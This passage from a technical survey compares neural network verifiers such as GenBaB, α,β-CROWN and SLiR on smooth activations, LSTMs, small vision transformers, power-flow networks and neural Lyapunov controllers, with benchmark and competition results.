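| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, GeLU | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 61 | 5 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 60 | 1 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 56 | 0 | 0 |

α-CROWN has its own lines for GeLU but breaks Mish into a chain of simpler functions and bounds each one separately. The looseness adds up along the chain, and the calculation slows down because the network becomes deeper in effect. On the MNIST network with Mish, α-CROWN took about 16,000 seconds for the whole set and SLiR about 6,000, each on four processor cores. A user with an unusual activation therefore has more to gain from SLiR than a user with sigmoids.

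On the CIFAR-10 network with GeLU, SLiR verified 21 images. SOL and LinSyn, two older methods that compute a fixed pair of lines for each neuron, verified 20 each. The upper limit from the attack is 60. The three methods draw tight lines in different ways, but each verified about a third of the limit, which suggests that further progress on this network needs splitting, narrower intervals or enclosures that join several neurons. SLiR works inside auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, so combining it with GenBaB's splitting looks feasible, but Kern and colleagues report results only without splitting.

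*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) introduces WraAct, which extends PRIMA's idea of enclosing several neurons together to general activations. It can enclose up to eight neurons together within ten seconds. The paper reports that WraAct verified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA on a set of 100, depending on the network. By comparison, GenBaB's lead over PRIMA on the digit networks ranged from 4 to 45 samples.

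*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a controlled test of Marabou's approach, which tightens the bounds on a sigmoid wherever a false counterexample turns up. The test measures the largest image distortion that each version of the verifier can certify. On a CIFAR-10 network that simulates fog, bounding lines alone certified an average distortion of 0.219. Branch-and-bound that kept fixed lines around the sigmoids and treated the rest of the network exactly reached 0.273. Refining the sigmoids as well raised this to 0.287, a gain of 5% with about four times the running time. Most of the improvement over bounding lines alone therefore came from treating the non-smooth parts of the network exactly.

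Much of the recent work on choosing splits still concerns ReLU. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried two splits in a row for each candidate neuron near the start of the search and measured the result before choosing. They report up to 57% more solved instances in tests with Marabou and α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, they counted how many other ReLUs became fixed as always on or always off, states that a sigmoid doesn't have. In α,β-CROWN, they measured the tightness of the intervals, which does have a counterpart for smooth operations. BBPS only estimates the effect of a single split, using linear functions computed before the search began. Given how much the choice of neuron mattered on sine, looking further ahead in the first few splits may be worth the extra computation there too.

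## Experiments on recurrent networks and vision transformers

In the classifiers above, each neuron applies one fixed activation function to a weighted sum. Recurrent networks and transformers also multiply and divide values that the network has computed, so the verifier must bound functions of two variables as well as functions of one.

### Where the products occur

Each hidden unit of an LSTM keeps a stored number c and an output h, and three sigmoids, called gates, control how the unit updates them. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, give the standard equations. In them, f, i and o are the gates and c̃ is a tanh of a weighted sum:

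c_new = f·c_old + i·c̃

h_new = o·tanh(c_new)

Each LSTM unit needs three products, three sigmoids and two tanhs per step, so an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps has about 670 products and 1,120 activations. Any looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next through the cell state.

In a transformer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, which in a vision transformer (ViT) is an image patch. Each of the three is a list of numbers. The head multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds the products to get a score. A softmax, which uses exponentials and a division, turns the scores into weights, and the head multiplies these by the values. Layer normalisation adds squares, a square root and another division, because it divides a token's centred numbers by the root of their mean square, as Ataei's *Conic Certification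 of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows. Shi and colleagues list all of these operations for their ViTs, which suggests that those models kept the layer normalisation that the competition's transformers avoid.

### Splitting helped little on LSTMs

Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs. The first classifies MNIST digits cut into seven strips. It was the hardest model in the main experiments of the paper that introduced PROVER, and they chose it because PROVER already verified more than 90% of the instances on the others. They trained the other two on CIFAR-10 photographs cut into four patches, and removed the easy and attackable images as they had for the photograph classifiers. The table shows the number of instances verified out of 100.

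| LSTM | ε | PROVER | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Even without splitting, α,β-CROWN beat the specialised tool on all three. Splitting verified only two, four and five more instances, and GenBaB left 80 and 86 of the CIFAR-10 instances unresolved.

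Shi and colleagues do not explain why the gain is so small, but the structure of an LSTM suggests some reasons. No split makes any of its operations exact, and a product needs splits on both inputs before its gap shrinks as fast as a sigmoid's. The precomputed cuts are also coarser for products, because the lookup table uses steps of 0.1 for operations with two inputs and 0.01 for those with one. Even with the larger steps, the table takes up 800 MB for two-input operations, compared with 4 MB for one-input operations.

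Most research on verifying recurrent networks has focused on finding better planes to bound their nonlinear operations. PROVER samples points on a surface such as σ(x)·tanh(y), fits an upper and a lower plane to them separately by linear programming, and then shifts the planes if they cut the surface. DeepPrism, by Lin and colleagues, chooses both planes together to keep the volume and surface area of the solid between them small. It can also divide the rectangle of input values into up to 16 parts and fit planes to each, but it averages these planes into a single bound, with weights tuned by gradient descent, instead of creating a subproblem for each part. Lin and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier verifiers in image, speech and sentiment tasks.

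Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split neurons, but only in plain recurrent networks, which have no gates or products. They rank neurons by an estimate of how much each contributes to the correct class's score, then split the highest-ranked ones in time order. After each split they recompute the intervals at all later steps, which GenBaB does not do. In its basic form, the method cuts at 0 and considers only neurons whose interval has 0 in its interior. That suits ReLU, which is exact after one such cut. But a tanh on the interval from 0 to 4 still has a gap of about 0.54 between its chord and the parallel tangent, and the method does not split that neuron further. Lin and Hong report verifying more samples than bound propagation alone for both ReLU and tanh, on photographs fed in as sequences and on pen strokes of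 digits.

### Four small vision transformers

The gains on ViTs were far larger. Shi and colleagues trained four on CIFAR-10, with one or two layers and three or six attention heads, and tested them at ε = 1/255 with 300 seconds per instance. The filter left 67 to 92 instances per model, so the limits are below 100. In the table, "ReLU only" is a control in which the verifier may split only ReLU neurons.

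| ViT | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | ReLU only | GenBaB | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| **Total** | **2** | **22** | **235** | **242** | **300** |

GenBaB verified 81% of the transformer instances, compared with 47% of those on the twelve photograph classifiers, which were filtered in the same way. So transformers are not always harder to verify, at least at this size. DeepT verified two instances in total, though the filter had already removed every instance that a simple method could prove.

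Most of GenBaB's gain on the vision transformers came from splitting ReLUs rather than smooth operations. The four models use ReLU in the small ordinary networks between their attention layers, and splitting only those ReLUs accounts for 213 of the 220 instances that GenBaB gained over α,β-CROWN without splitting. Splitting the smooth operations as well added the other seven. Shi and colleagues ran this ReLU-only control with two rules for choosing neurons, their own BBPS and the tool's default rule for ReLU networks, and the counts were identical.

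The ViT results are strong evidence that branch-and-bound works on transformers with ReLUs, but only weak evidence that splitting the products and the softmax helps. The verifier still had to bound the attention layers with adjustable lines and planes, but at ε = 1/255 these were apparently tight enough for most instances once splitting had made the ReLUs exact. This may also explain how PyRAT verified 70 of the competition's ViT instances, since its developers describe splits only on inputs and ReLU neurons.

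Many transformers in ordinary use have no ReLUs. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, uses GeLU, so a verifier that splits only ReLUs would have nothing to split. GenBaB can split GeLU neurons, which helped on the photograph classifiers. Shi and colleagues did not try it on a GeLU transformer, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over.

### Attention without the rest of the transformer

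Two experiments on bare attention layers give a better idea of what splitting does for products and softmax, and they disagree.

In the first experiment, Shi and colleagues tested three single-layer attention networks that classify MNIST digits, using 500 images at ε = 0.02. The networks came from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, who had derived tighter bounds for the softmax.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | PGD limit |
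|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| A-medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| A-big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

Splitting verified 129 more instances across the three networks. Shi and colleagues remark that, of their models, only the ViTs and the power-flow networks contain ReLUs. If that remark covers these three networks, the whole gain came from splitting smooth operations. On A-big, α,β-CROWN without splitting did worse than Wei and colleagues' method, and even GenBaB failed to verify 250 instances that the attack could not break.

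*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) reports the other experiment. It ran α,β-CROWN with branch-and-bound on tiny synthetic attention blocks with four tokens, allowing 600 seconds per instance, and compared it with the paper's own verifier, Vertex-CROWN, which does not split. The table shows the number of instances certified out of 24.

| Block | Fixed lines | Adjusted lines | With splitting | Vertex-CROWN |
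|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 16, ε = 0.05 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Width 32, ε = 0.03 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Here splitting certified one more instance out of 48. It took 268 and 395 seconds per instance on average, compared with less than 0.05 for Vertex-CROWN. Four runs ended in errors and 25 in "unknown". The averages are about what they would be if every "unknown" run had used the full 600 seconds, so most of those runs probably stopped at the time limit, and splitting might have certified more instances with a longer one.

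This is weak evidence against splitting, because there were only 24 instances per block and a competitor chose the blocks and ran the tool. It still fits the ReLU-only control, because Rezazadeh and Davoodi treat these blocks separately from their full ones, which add a small ordinary network after the attention. It fits less well with the 67 instances that splitting gained on A-medium. The networks differ in training, size and ε, and nobody has run a control on them that separates the effect of splitting the softmax from that of splitting the products.

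### Tighter bounds for attention

Vertex-CROWN finds the smallest possible weighted sum of the softmax outputs, given the coefficients and an interval for each score. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that this minimum occurs where every score is at one end of its interval. The scores with the smallest coefficients are at their upper ends and the rest are at their lower ends, so for K tokens there are only K + 1 candidates to check.

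Suppose three tokens have scores between −1 and 1 and coefficients 0, 1 and 2. Raising none of the scores gives 1, raising only the first gives 0.32, raising the first two gives 0.60, and raising all three gives 1 again. The exact minimum is 0.32, and no method that uses only the three intervals can prove a higher lower bound.

On a one-layer attention model that uses 16 patches to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, this raised the share of correctly classified images certified at ε = 0.03 from 20.3% with fixed lines to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share at the same ε rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested full blocks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with a model that classified only 34.6% of them correctly. At ε = 0.01, they certified 2.6% of all the images, up from 0.4%.

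An exact softmax bound removes only part of the looseness, because the intervals still treat the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same image, and the method still bounds the values separately from the weights. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured the losses on tiny test cases. For a single attention row, the final gap averaged 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the values. In a separate case where a ReLU layer followed the attention, the loss from relaxing that layer was 0.625. The two cases are not directly comparable, but the control on the ViTs would also lead us to expect a large loss at the ReLUs.

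Ataei attributes the difficulty to the products of queries and keys. He proves that when the query and the keys can all vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm finds it, even with softmax included. He also shows that bounding one operation at a time loses precision because it adds up the worst case of each operation, even when no single input produces all of them. His method bounds the operations of a head jointly. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty for the linear methods he compared. Each certificate covers a single head under perturbations of that head's inputs, so even together they do not prove anything about GPT-2's output.

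Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work on the same products with simpler means. Of a product's two equally good lower planes, L₁ and L₂, the higher one at each point gives a tighter bound than either plane alone. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

Bounding this ReLU from below by a line α(L₂ − L₁), with α between 0 and 1, gives a weighted average of the two planes, the same family that GenBaB tunes. With this ReLU form, methods for ReLU networks, in principle including splitting, can be applied to products. A split would determine which plane is higher, but it would not make the product exact. Liu and colleagues do not split, but they tested 1,400 sentiment-classification tasks on ten models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, and got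 tighter results than a method with one fixed plane on most of them. They write that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage".

### How small these transformers are

The experiments with splitting used models with one or two layers. The competition's transformers, which came from the same research group, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and represents each token by 768 numbers. Its attention matrices alone hold about 28 million parameters, more than 370 times as many as the larger competition model has in total.

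For a verifier, the number of smooth operations matters more than the number of parameters. GPT-2 small computes about 727,000 attention weights on a text of 100 tokens, where each token attends to itself and the ones before it. The competition's three-layer transformer computes about 2,300. Each of GPT-2's attention scores is a sum of 64 products, and each weight then multiplies 64 numbers, for a total of about 93 million products, each with a gap between the planes that bound it. GenBaB splits one neuron at a time, and it left 58 of 300 instances unresolved on transformers with at most two layers.

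## Networks that predict optimal power flow

In ml4acopf, the competition's power-flow benchmark, the part that makes the predictions uses only ReLUs. A second part uses sines, squares and products to check each prediction against the physical laws of an electric grid. In 2026 the best tool solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances.

### What the solver computes, and why a network imitates it

A grid connects generators and customers through lines that meet at points called buses. The voltage at each bus has a magnitude V and a phase angle θ, which measures how far its wave is ahead of the waves at other buses. Customers draw active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. The alternating-current optimal power flow problem (ACOPF) is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet the demand at every bus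 without overloading a line or moving a voltage outside its allowed range.

The difference in phase angle drives active power along a line. For a line with reactance x and no resistance between buses i and j, the active power P and the reactive power Q are

P = V_i·V_j·sin(θ_i − θ_j) / x

Q = (V_i² − V_i·V_j·cos(θ_i − θ_j)) / x

The line is overloaded if P² + Q² exceeds the square of its rating. Checking one line therefore takes a sine, a cosine, several products and several squares. Real lines also have resistance, which adds more terms of the same kinds.

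The AC power flow equations make optimal power flow non-convex. An iterative solver may therefore find a plan that is only locally optimal, and it must solve the problem again when demand changes. A trained network instead predicts a plan in a single forward pass. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) describes these models as extremely fast and highly accurate, but computationally hard to verify.

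Such a network usually learns from solved examples, with the demand as input and the solver's plan as the target. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which can be tiny even if the plan for some unusual demand badly violates a limit. This matters less if the network only gives the solver a starting point, because the solver finishes the calculation and a bad start only slows it down. A proof is most useful when the plan goes to the grid without passing through a solver.

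### How ml4acopf puts the physics inside the network

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed the benchmark. Their description appears in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and in the later competition reports. The network has two components, one after the other:

1. The first takes the active and reactive demand and predicts a solution to the optimisation problem. It consists only of matrix multiplications and ReLUs.
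2. The second takes this solution and computes how far it violates each constraint. It contains sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, and Shi and colleagues also list products.

The proposers put the second component in the network because the property language had no trigonometric functions at the time. With version 2.0 of the language, the physics could in principle move into the property. But according to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 benchmark came with properties in both the old and the new version, so the networks presumably still compute the sines. In the notation h(x) = s(f(x)) from the first section, the file that holds f also contains most of the specification s.

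The benchmark has four kinds of property, one for each kind of constraint. The last column lists what the formulas above require, assuming the first component predicts generator outputs and voltages directly.

| Constraint | Requirement | Operations needed for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Power balance | Net power at each bus equals the sum of the flows on its lines | Sine, cosine, products, squares |
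| Thermal limits | Flow on each line stays within its limits | Sine, cosine, products, squares |
| Generation bounds | Active and reactive output of each generator stay within its limits | Comparison with a limit |
| Voltage bounds | Voltage magnitude at each bus stays within its limits | Comparison with a limit |

If that assumption is right, two of the four kinds need little or no physics and should be much easier to verify. The published descriptions do not explain the role of the sigmoids. Designers often use a sigmoid to keep a raw prediction within an allowed range, such as between a generator's lowest and highest output, and any quantity treated this way would satisfy its bound automatically. Neither competition report breaks the results down by kind of property, so it is unclear how many of the verified instances belong to the two easier kinds.

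The networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and between 22 and 402 inputs. At two inputs per point of demand, 22 and 402 inputs correspond to 11 and 201 points, which matches two standard test grids with 14 and 300 buses. The 2026 set has nine networks and 23 property files, which make 69 instances, so each property apparently runs on three networks. The descriptions omit how the three differ. If some replace the sines and squares with piecewise-linear approximations, part of the benchmark does not test smooth operations.

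Each property allows demand to vary around a profile with a known feasible solution and requires the violation to stay below a threshold. For power balance, the threshold must be above zero because a network that predicts continuous numbers will almost never satisfy an equation exactly. The proposers adjusted both the size of the variation and the threshold so that a simple PGD attack did not easily find a counterexample.

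### The products cost more than the sines

A single transmission line shows where a verifier loses precision in the second component. Suppose x is 0.1 in normalised units, both voltages lie between 0.94 and 1.06, and the angle difference lies between 0.2 and 0.3 radians. The active flow is then 10·V_i·V_j·sin θ, or about 2.5 in the middle of these ranges.

Over such a short interval the sine is almost straight. The gap between its chord and the parallel tangent is less than 0.0004, which adds less than 0.004 to the uncertainty in the flow. The verifier also multiplies the sine by the product of the two voltages. The sine lies between 0.199 and 0.296 and the voltage product between 0.88 and 1.12, so their widths are 0.097 and 0.24. At the centre, the gap between the verifier's upper and lower planes for this multiplication is half the product of the widths, or 0.0116. This adds 0.116 to the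 uncertainty in the flow, about thirty times the contribution of the sine and nearly 5% of the flow itself.

The calculation also shows how much the verifier's bounds depend on the ReLU component. If that component's bounds place the angle difference only between −1 and 1, the gap from the same product grows to about 2, nearly as large as the flow. The balance at a bus adds up the flows on all its lines, so their gaps add up too. A verifier therefore needs tight intervals for the predicted voltages and angles before it bounds the power flow equations, and those intervals come from a network with no smooth operations.

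### The first result: 22 of 23

Shi and colleagues were the first to support this kind of problem. They tested GenBaB on the 23 instances in the benchmark's 2023 version. A PGD attack found a counterexample to one, and GenBaB verified the other 22. They also ran GenBaB with splitting restricted or switched off.

| Splitting | Verified out of 22 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| ReLU neurons only, chosen by the tool's usual rule for ReLU networks | 18 |
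| ReLU neurons only, chosen by BBPS | 21 |
| Any neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation, chosen by BBPS | 22 |

Five of the six instances that splitting added needed only ReLU splits. The other came from splitting the neurons that feed sines, products and squares. As with the vision transformers, this is little evidence that splitting the smooth operations helps.

When only ReLUs could be split, BBPS verified three more instances than the usual rule for choosing neurons, whereas the two rules gave identical counts on the transformers. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference, and with 22 instances it could be partly chance. GenBaB verified all 22 instances, so the results do not show how it would do on harder instances of the same kind.

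### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, ml4acopf was in the extended track and four tools solved instances. In 2026 it moved to the regular track, where eight teams entered nine tools. The time limits averaged ten minutes per instance. The table combines the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues with the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool has no result for that year.

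| Tool | Verified 2025 | Falsified 2025 | Verified 2026 | Falsified 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 34 | 6 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 13 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 54, not proofs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 0, and 15 wrong answers |

α,β-CROWN solved 63 of the 69 instances in 2025 and 68 in 2026. The increase could come from improvements to the tool or from differences between the two sets. Its result is much better than the 123 of 200 it reached on the competition's vision transformers, but the descriptions of ml4acopf mention no filter like the one that removed the easy transformer instances.

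SobolBox came second in 2025, with 57 instances and 90.5 points out of a possible 100, although its "verified" answers rest on sampling and not on proof. α,β-CROWN proved at least 48 of the 54 properties that SobolBox claimed to verify. α,β-CROWN falsified five of the benchmark's 69 properties, so at most 64 can be true. It proved 58 of these, and none of SobolBox's 54 claims contradicted a known counterexample, so the two sets must share at least 48 properties. At most six of SobolBox's claims therefore rest on its samples alone. In 2026 a revised version of SobolBox claimed no proofs on this benchmark, and its total fell from 57 to 3.

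Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, first requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly when the organisers ran the network on it, then allowing a tolerance of one millionth because rounding can differ between machines. The results on ml4acopf, including SobolBox's second place, are the same under both scorings.

PyRAT's result rose only from 39 to 40 when the team moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, although its NN4Sys count quadrupled in the same year. Computing power was evidently not what limited PyRAT on power flow. The lack of splits on smooth operations is probably not the main cause either, since GenBaB verified 21 of 22 instances while splitting only ReLUs. Looser enclosures of the products and sines are a more likely explanation. Input splitting offers little help because even the smallest network has 22 inputs.

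SuperSimple, which does not split, verified 17 instances, about a quarter of the 62 that α,β-CROWN verified. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the verifier without splitting verified 16 of 22, nearly three quarters. These fractions are hard to compare because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and on three times as many instances. Some of NNV's and n2v's answers may be probabilistic estimates.

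The proposers tuned the properties until their own simple attack found no counterexamples. Even so, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples to six of the 69 properties in 2026. NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and SobolBox found three each, and SuperSimple's PGD attack found none. Testing only with a simple attack would therefore have missed six false properties. A stronger search for counterexamples would have been enough to expose these six, but ruling out counterexamples to the remaining properties required proof.

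### What a grid operator would need

If an instance is verified, then for every demand within a small range around one profile, the predicted plan violates one kind of constraint by no more than a given threshold. Simulation could not establish this, because the range contains infinitely many demands. An operator would still need more than this guarantee before using the network without a solver.

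The proposers set the thresholds by what an attack could find, whereas an operator would base them on the overload a line can tolerate or the imbalance the grid's controls can absorb. A proof with a threshold ten times too large is of no use to an operator. If a network fails at the operator's threshold, it may need retraining, and a better verifier would not change that.

Covering the full range of demand is harder, because demand changes over a day and over a year by far more than a small range around one profile. Tiling a region ten times as wide for every input with ranges of the original size would take 10^22 proofs for the smallest network and 10^402 for the largest. Verifying the whole region at once would avoid this, but the intervals entering the products would be much wider, and so would the gaps between the planes.

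The range around the profile also contains many cases that would never occur, and the proposers acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. Each demand can vary independently within the range, while real demands tend to rise and fall together with the weather and the time of day. A property could instead describe all the demands through a few factors, such as the overall level and the shares of two or three regions, which a linear layer in front of the network would turn into individual demands. The verifier would then have perhaps five inputs instead of 402, and input splitting would become practical, as it is for the image generators in cGAN. No published result for ml4acopf uses such a property.

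Checking the constraints separately also misses how they are linked. If the predicted plan slightly violates the power balance, the real grid will not settle at the predicted voltages. Generators will make up the difference, so the actual flows will differ from those the benchmark computes. Proving that the predicted flow on a line stays within its limit therefore does not quite show that the actual flow will. An operator would also want the guarantee to hold after the loss of any single line or generator, which changes the equations. The benchmark's four kinds of property do not cover this case.

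### Direct-current power flow, where the physics is linear

Engineers often simplify the problem by ignoring resistance, fixing every voltage magnitude at 1 and replacing sin θ with θ. The flow on a line is then (θ_i − θ_j)/x. This approximation is called "DC power flow", although the grid still carries alternating current. Replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of about 1.5% at an angle difference of 0.3 radians and 6% at 0.6.

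The simplification makes all the flows linear functions of the generation and the demand, so the second component consists only of a matrix multiplication and comparisons with the limits. Combining it with a ReLU network gives a larger piecewise-linear network. GPU-based branch-and-bound verifiers for ReLU networks can handle this with their standard methods, and the search is complete in principle.

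One proof can also cover all the limits. The largest violation is the maximum over these limits, and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so a tree of ReLUs can compute it. A grid with 400 lines has 800 limits, one for each direction of flow on each line, so the tree needs 799 extra ReLUs in ten layers. This replaces 800 verification problems with one, but gives the verifier more neurons to split.

The results apply only to the simplified DC model of the grid. DC power flow has no reactive power or varying voltages, so the properties on voltage bounds and reactive generation cannot be stated in it. A plan that provably satisfies the DC limits can still overload a line once reactive power and losses are included. The comparison does show what makes ml4acopf hard to verify. Both versions have the same kind of prediction network, but the AC version adds smooth operations for every line.

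### Bounding the error against the true physics

In ml4acopf, the verifier checks a predicted plan against limits. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis instead look for the largest possible distance between a network's prediction and the true solution of the AC power-flow equations. They include the equations in the verification problem, so the search ranges over states the physical grid can reach. This partly addresses the gap between predicted and real flows.

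The problem they start from has no sines. If e and f are the horizontal and vertical parts of a voltage seen as an arrow of length V at angle θ, then

V_i·V_j·sin(θ_i − θ_j) = f_i·e_j − e_i·f_j

and the cosine term becomes e_i·e_j + f_i·f_j. Written in this way, the equations of the grid contain only products and squares. Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable for its two pieces. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program, a type of problem that commercial solvers accept but that Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis call intractable here.

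Their method, Sequential Targeted Tightening, first replaces the problem with a loose convex version whose maximum is easier to compute. Because the loose version allows every solution that the original allows, its maximum is a valid upper bound on the error. The method then adds cuts, extra inequalities that every solution to the original problem satisfies but the current loose solution violates. It stops when the bound is tight enough or good enough for the purpose. Unlike a split in GenBaB, a cut keeps a single problem and narrows the set of solutions it allows.

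They trained networks for test grids with 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses and compared their method with the commercial solver Gurobi 11.0. The method often gave far tighter guarantees than Gurobi's upper bound. Because Gurobi is a general-purpose solver, the comparison does not show whether the method would do better than a verifier such as α,β-CROWN on ml4acopf. The properties being checked also differ, since a small prediction error does not guarantee that a plan respects every limit, and a plan that does can still be far from optimal.

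A newer line of work changes the network instead of the verifier. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) aims to improve worst-case guarantees during training. It cites earlier papers on worst-case guarantees for networks that learn optimal power flow (2020) and on minimising worst-case violations (2022). The idea resembles the robust training of image classifiers and seems well suited to power flow, because physics fixes the operations in the checking component and training can change only the predictions that enter them. If training keeps the predicted voltages and angles in narrow ranges as demand varies, the gaps in the products shrink in proportion.

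## Neural Lyapunov functions and learned controllers

The power-flow network makes one prediction, which is checked once against the physics. A network that controls a machine runs in a loop. It takes the machine's state as input, for example a drone's position, tilt and speed, and sets the motors, which change the state for the next step. A proof about such a controller has to cover every step.

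A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove that a system settles at its target by checking single steps. It is a function V of the state that equals 0 at the target, is positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step, like the energy of a ball that rolls around in a bowl until friction brings it to rest. Finding one by hand is difficult for most nonlinear systems, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as V, sometimes together with the controller. Training uses only sample states, so a verifier has to prove that these conditions hold for all the others.

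### Stability as a property of one step

Let x be the state and x⁺ the state one time step later, which depends on x and on the controller's response to it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a small positive constant. With κ = 0.01, V loses at least 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps less than 0.005% of it is left.

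An upright rod with a motor at its base is a simple example. Ignore inertia, let θ be the lean in radians, and suppose that

θ⁺ = θ + 0.1·(sin θ − 0.8·tanh 2θ).

The sine term is gravity's torque, which pulls the rod further over. The tanh term is the controller's torque, which never exceeds 0.8 of gravity's maximum. V(θ) = |θ| decreases as long as the controller's torque exceeds gravity's, which holds up to about 0.84 radians, or 48 degrees. Beyond that the rod falls. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a system returns to its target, is therefore the leans between −0.84 and 0.84 radians. With κ = 0.01 the condition is stricter and holds only up to about 0.69, so a proof covers a somewhat smaller region than the true one.

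Verifiers need a box of inputs, and the region of attraction is rarely a box. On the box from −1 to 1, the decrease condition is false for the larger leans. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a threshold ρ and ask for the decrease only where V(x) < ρ. For every x in the box B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and x⁺ is still in B. With a maximum for "or" and a minimum for "and", this becomes

h(x) = max( V(x) − ρ, min( (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x⁺), d(x⁺) ) ) ≥ 0,

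where d is the distance to the nearest side of the box, counted as negative outside it. If the property holds, every state in B with V(x) < ρ belongs to the region of attraction. The tool looks for the largest provable ρ by repeated verification, raising ρ after a success and lowering it after a failure.

Earlier methods required the Lyapunov decrease condition to hold on the whole box, then took the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which this needlessly excludes part of the region. Let x⁺ = 0.9x and V(x) = x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. Every state in this square moves straight towards the centre, so the whole square, with an area of 4, is safe. The older method certifies only the disc of radius 1, with an area of about 3.14.

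### The target is the hardest point to verify

At the target, V(x) and V(x⁺) are both 0, so the minimum of h is exactly 0. With a minimum of 0, branch-and-bound may never finish on a general smooth network. Every instance that includes the target has this minimum, and whether the tool can finish depends on the shape of V.

For the rod with V = |θ|, one cut is enough. Split the interval at 0 and consider the leans from 0 to 0.6. There sin θ is at most θ, and tanh 2θ lies above its chord, 1.389θ. Substituting both lines gives

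θ⁺ ≤ θ + 0.1θ − 0.08·1.389θ ≈ 0.989θ,

which is below the required 0.99θ. The two sides are equal only at θ = 0, where the condition allows it. The left half is the mirror image, so the proof covers all leans up to 0.6, including the target itself.

With V = θ², the same method fails on every interval that starts at 0, however short. The curve 0.99θ² is flat at 0, so a line that passes through 0 and stays below the curve cannot have a positive slope. The line above (θ⁺)² must have a positive slope, because (θ⁺)² is positive at the other end of the interval. The bound therefore stays slightly negative, and the verifier keeps splitting forever.

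Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN to prioritize cuts at the target. Another common remedy is to leave out a small region around the target. A tutorial for control engineers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), verifies the decrease of V only on a shell c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, exclude a ball around the target. This shows that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target and stays there, which is weaker than convergence but good enough for most machines if the neighbourhood is small.

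### Where the smooth operations come from

The networks need not contain any smooth operations. Yang and colleagues use leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a slight slope for negative inputs. The curvature comes from the physics and from the Lyapunov function V.

For a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, the sideways acceleration is the total thrust of its two rotors times the sine of its tilt angle, divided by its mass. The controller sets the thrust, so the verifier has to bound the product of a network output and a sine. The Lyapunov function V is quadratic in the state for the quadrotors, which adds more products.

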